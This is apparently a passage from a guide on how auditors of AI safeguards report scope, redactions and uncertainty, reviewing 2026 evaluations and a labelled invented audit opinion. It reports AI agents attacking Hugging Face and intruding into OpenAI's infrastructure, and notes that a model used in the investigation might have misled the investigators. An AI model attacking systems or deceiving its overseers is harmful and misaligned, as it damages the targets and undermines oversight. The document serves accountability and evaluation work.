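Redactions are easier to assess if the auditor describes what is missing. For example, the auditor could write, "The company removed the number of banned accounts, so readers can't check whether bans are common." Readers then know which conclusion to doubt, and the number stays secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a redacted or summarised version. They also want findings to lapse automatically when a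 key assumption stops being true.

### How three evaluations of 2026 report their limits

In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They studied an incident rather than a safeguard, but most of the list still applies.

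The report states its scope clearly enough that readers can't mistake it for a general judgement on OpenAI's safety. It lists the seven questions agreed with OpenAI, notes that OpenAI asked for one of them, and gives the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It also names what the investigators could not examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for repairs, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

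Wijk and colleagues are equally open about the limits of their access. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. They had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's own standard for a thorough investigation includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. The August investigation did neither for the main model, so it could describe the agents' behaviour but not how training had produced it. Wijk and colleagues list that question among those they did not cover.

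The investigators also mark which facts came from OpenAI. They write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and add that they noticed no sign of redaction. They also write that OpenAI "stated" that the research model was not intended for production. These verbs let readers separate the company's statements from the investigators' findings without checking a footnote.

The report is less precise about some of its numbers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity, but the main text gives no interval. A sample of 100 supports "over 95%" at 95% confidence only if the investigators could trace at least 99 of the messages. The conclusion may well be right, but reporting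 the number traced would have let readers check it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. The public report marks every paraphrase with special brackets. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't verify this statement, but it is still useful because the investigators could have changed it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe what was removed.

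The investigators also edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders and that this influenced some drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. This is unusually frank, but readers still can't see the earlier drafts. An auditor of safeguards can reduce the problem by writing the possible conclusions into the plan before testing: "supported" for no failures in 299 answers, "undecided" for one to six, and "refuted" for seven or more.

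Mother Jones called the August investigation incomplete, partly because it relied on AI agents for the analysis. That criticism is fair, but it is more troubling that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators disclosed this in their report and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

Recording the limits also improved the evidence. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in their second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Auditors should therefore show the company their list of limitations before publication, while there is still time to remove some of them.

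METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026 and a similar statement about redactions. With those dates, someone reading the report that summer would know that it didn't cover GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The statement about redactions applies to all four companies at once. That works when the statement is favourable, but if one company had removed something important, readers would need to know which one.

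METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms for a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they had assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The summary does well on the list's items about dates and unverified company statements, but it gives readers no way to judge the redactions.

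### The opinion on the invented audit

The company, results and dates in this opinion are all invented:

> This is a qualified opinion on configuration 41, tested 1–14 March. The evidence supports Claim A, that under 1% of prohibited cyber requests get through, for single requests from the agreed class without adaptive attack. One of 300 requests timed out, and none of the other 299 got through (95% upper bound: 0.997%). The evidence supports Claim B, that the output monitor catches at least 90% of violating answers, for the monitor tested alone on a helpful-only model's answers. It caught 190 of 200 (95% interval: 91% to 97.6%), but only 33 of the 40 answers about large-scale scanning. The auditor could not confirm Claim C, that the audit endpoint runs the public configuration. It found no significant difference in refusals across 200 requests, but would probably have missed a difference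 of 5 percentage points. Claims A and B may therefore not hold for the public system. The company refused access to its configuration files. The auditor did not verify the company's statement that all servers ran configuration 41, and assumed that nobody altered the answers. The company redacted the detailed policy, so readers cannot check the grading of borderline cases. The auditor used 900 of 1,000 approved queries. This opinion lapses when configuration 41 changes, or after twelve months.

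The choice of a qualified opinion is debatable because Claim C affects everything else, and accounting rules can require a disclaimer when a gap is that widespread. The auditor chose the milder opinion because its comparison would probably have revealed a large difference, and because it had no reason to suspect deception. If the auditor had caught the company altering even one answer, it should have disclaimed an opinion on all three claims.

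### If one answer fails

If one of the 299 answers had given the user a working attack, the second paragraph would read: "The evidence neither confirms nor refutes Claim A. One of 299 requests got through (0.33%; 95% upper bound 1.6%)." The opinion should also describe the failure in general terms, since a complete exploit is more worrying than a borderline answer about scanning.

The auditor couldn't rescue the claim by using its 100 reserve queries, as the company might ask. Even if all 100 answers complied with the policy, the upper bound would fall only to about 1.2%, and the plan had already set the sample at 300 requests. The company may be more tempted to argue that the one answer didn't really violate the policy, so the plan should send disputed answers to a third expert, who grades them alongside other answers without knowing which one decides the result.

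A single failure doesn't mean the safeguards are much worse than the company promised. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, as the tests of the separate layers suggest, an auditor would see at least one failure in 299 answers about 45% of the time. Two equally good systems could easily receive different conclusions, so readers should compare the intervals as well as the words "supported" and "undecided".

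### If the company replaces a filter the day before launch

Suppose all 299 answers were clean, and the company wants to quote the opinion when it launches the system in another country. The day before the launch, the company replaces the topical classifier to fix the weakness on large-scale scanning. The system now runs configuration 42, so the opinion on configuration 41 has lapsed.

The auditor can't repeat the test of Claim A overnight, because grading 300 new answers at five minutes per answer would take each expert 25 hours. But it can quickly run the 200 stored violating answers through the new monitor, since the experts have already graded them. If the new classifier misses malware that the old one caught, the company will know before the launch. A good result is weaker evidence, because the engineers may have built the new classifier around the answers that the old one missed.

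A weaker conclusion about Claim A still holds if the model and its system prompt haven't changed. In the original test, the model wrote violating answers to 12 of the 299 requests, which the monitor then blocked. Even if the new filters blocked nothing, the upper bound on the share of such requests that get through would be about 6.4%. That is well above the promised 1%, but it shows how much protection the refusal training provides without the filters.

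The auditor should publish a short notice: "The opinion on configuration 41 does not apply to configuration 42. The auditor will give no opinion on Claims A, B or C for configuration 42 until it has completed new tests." The company can still launch, and it may be right to do so if the new classifier closes a gap. But the contract should forbid the company from quoting the old opinion in the announcement without this notice.
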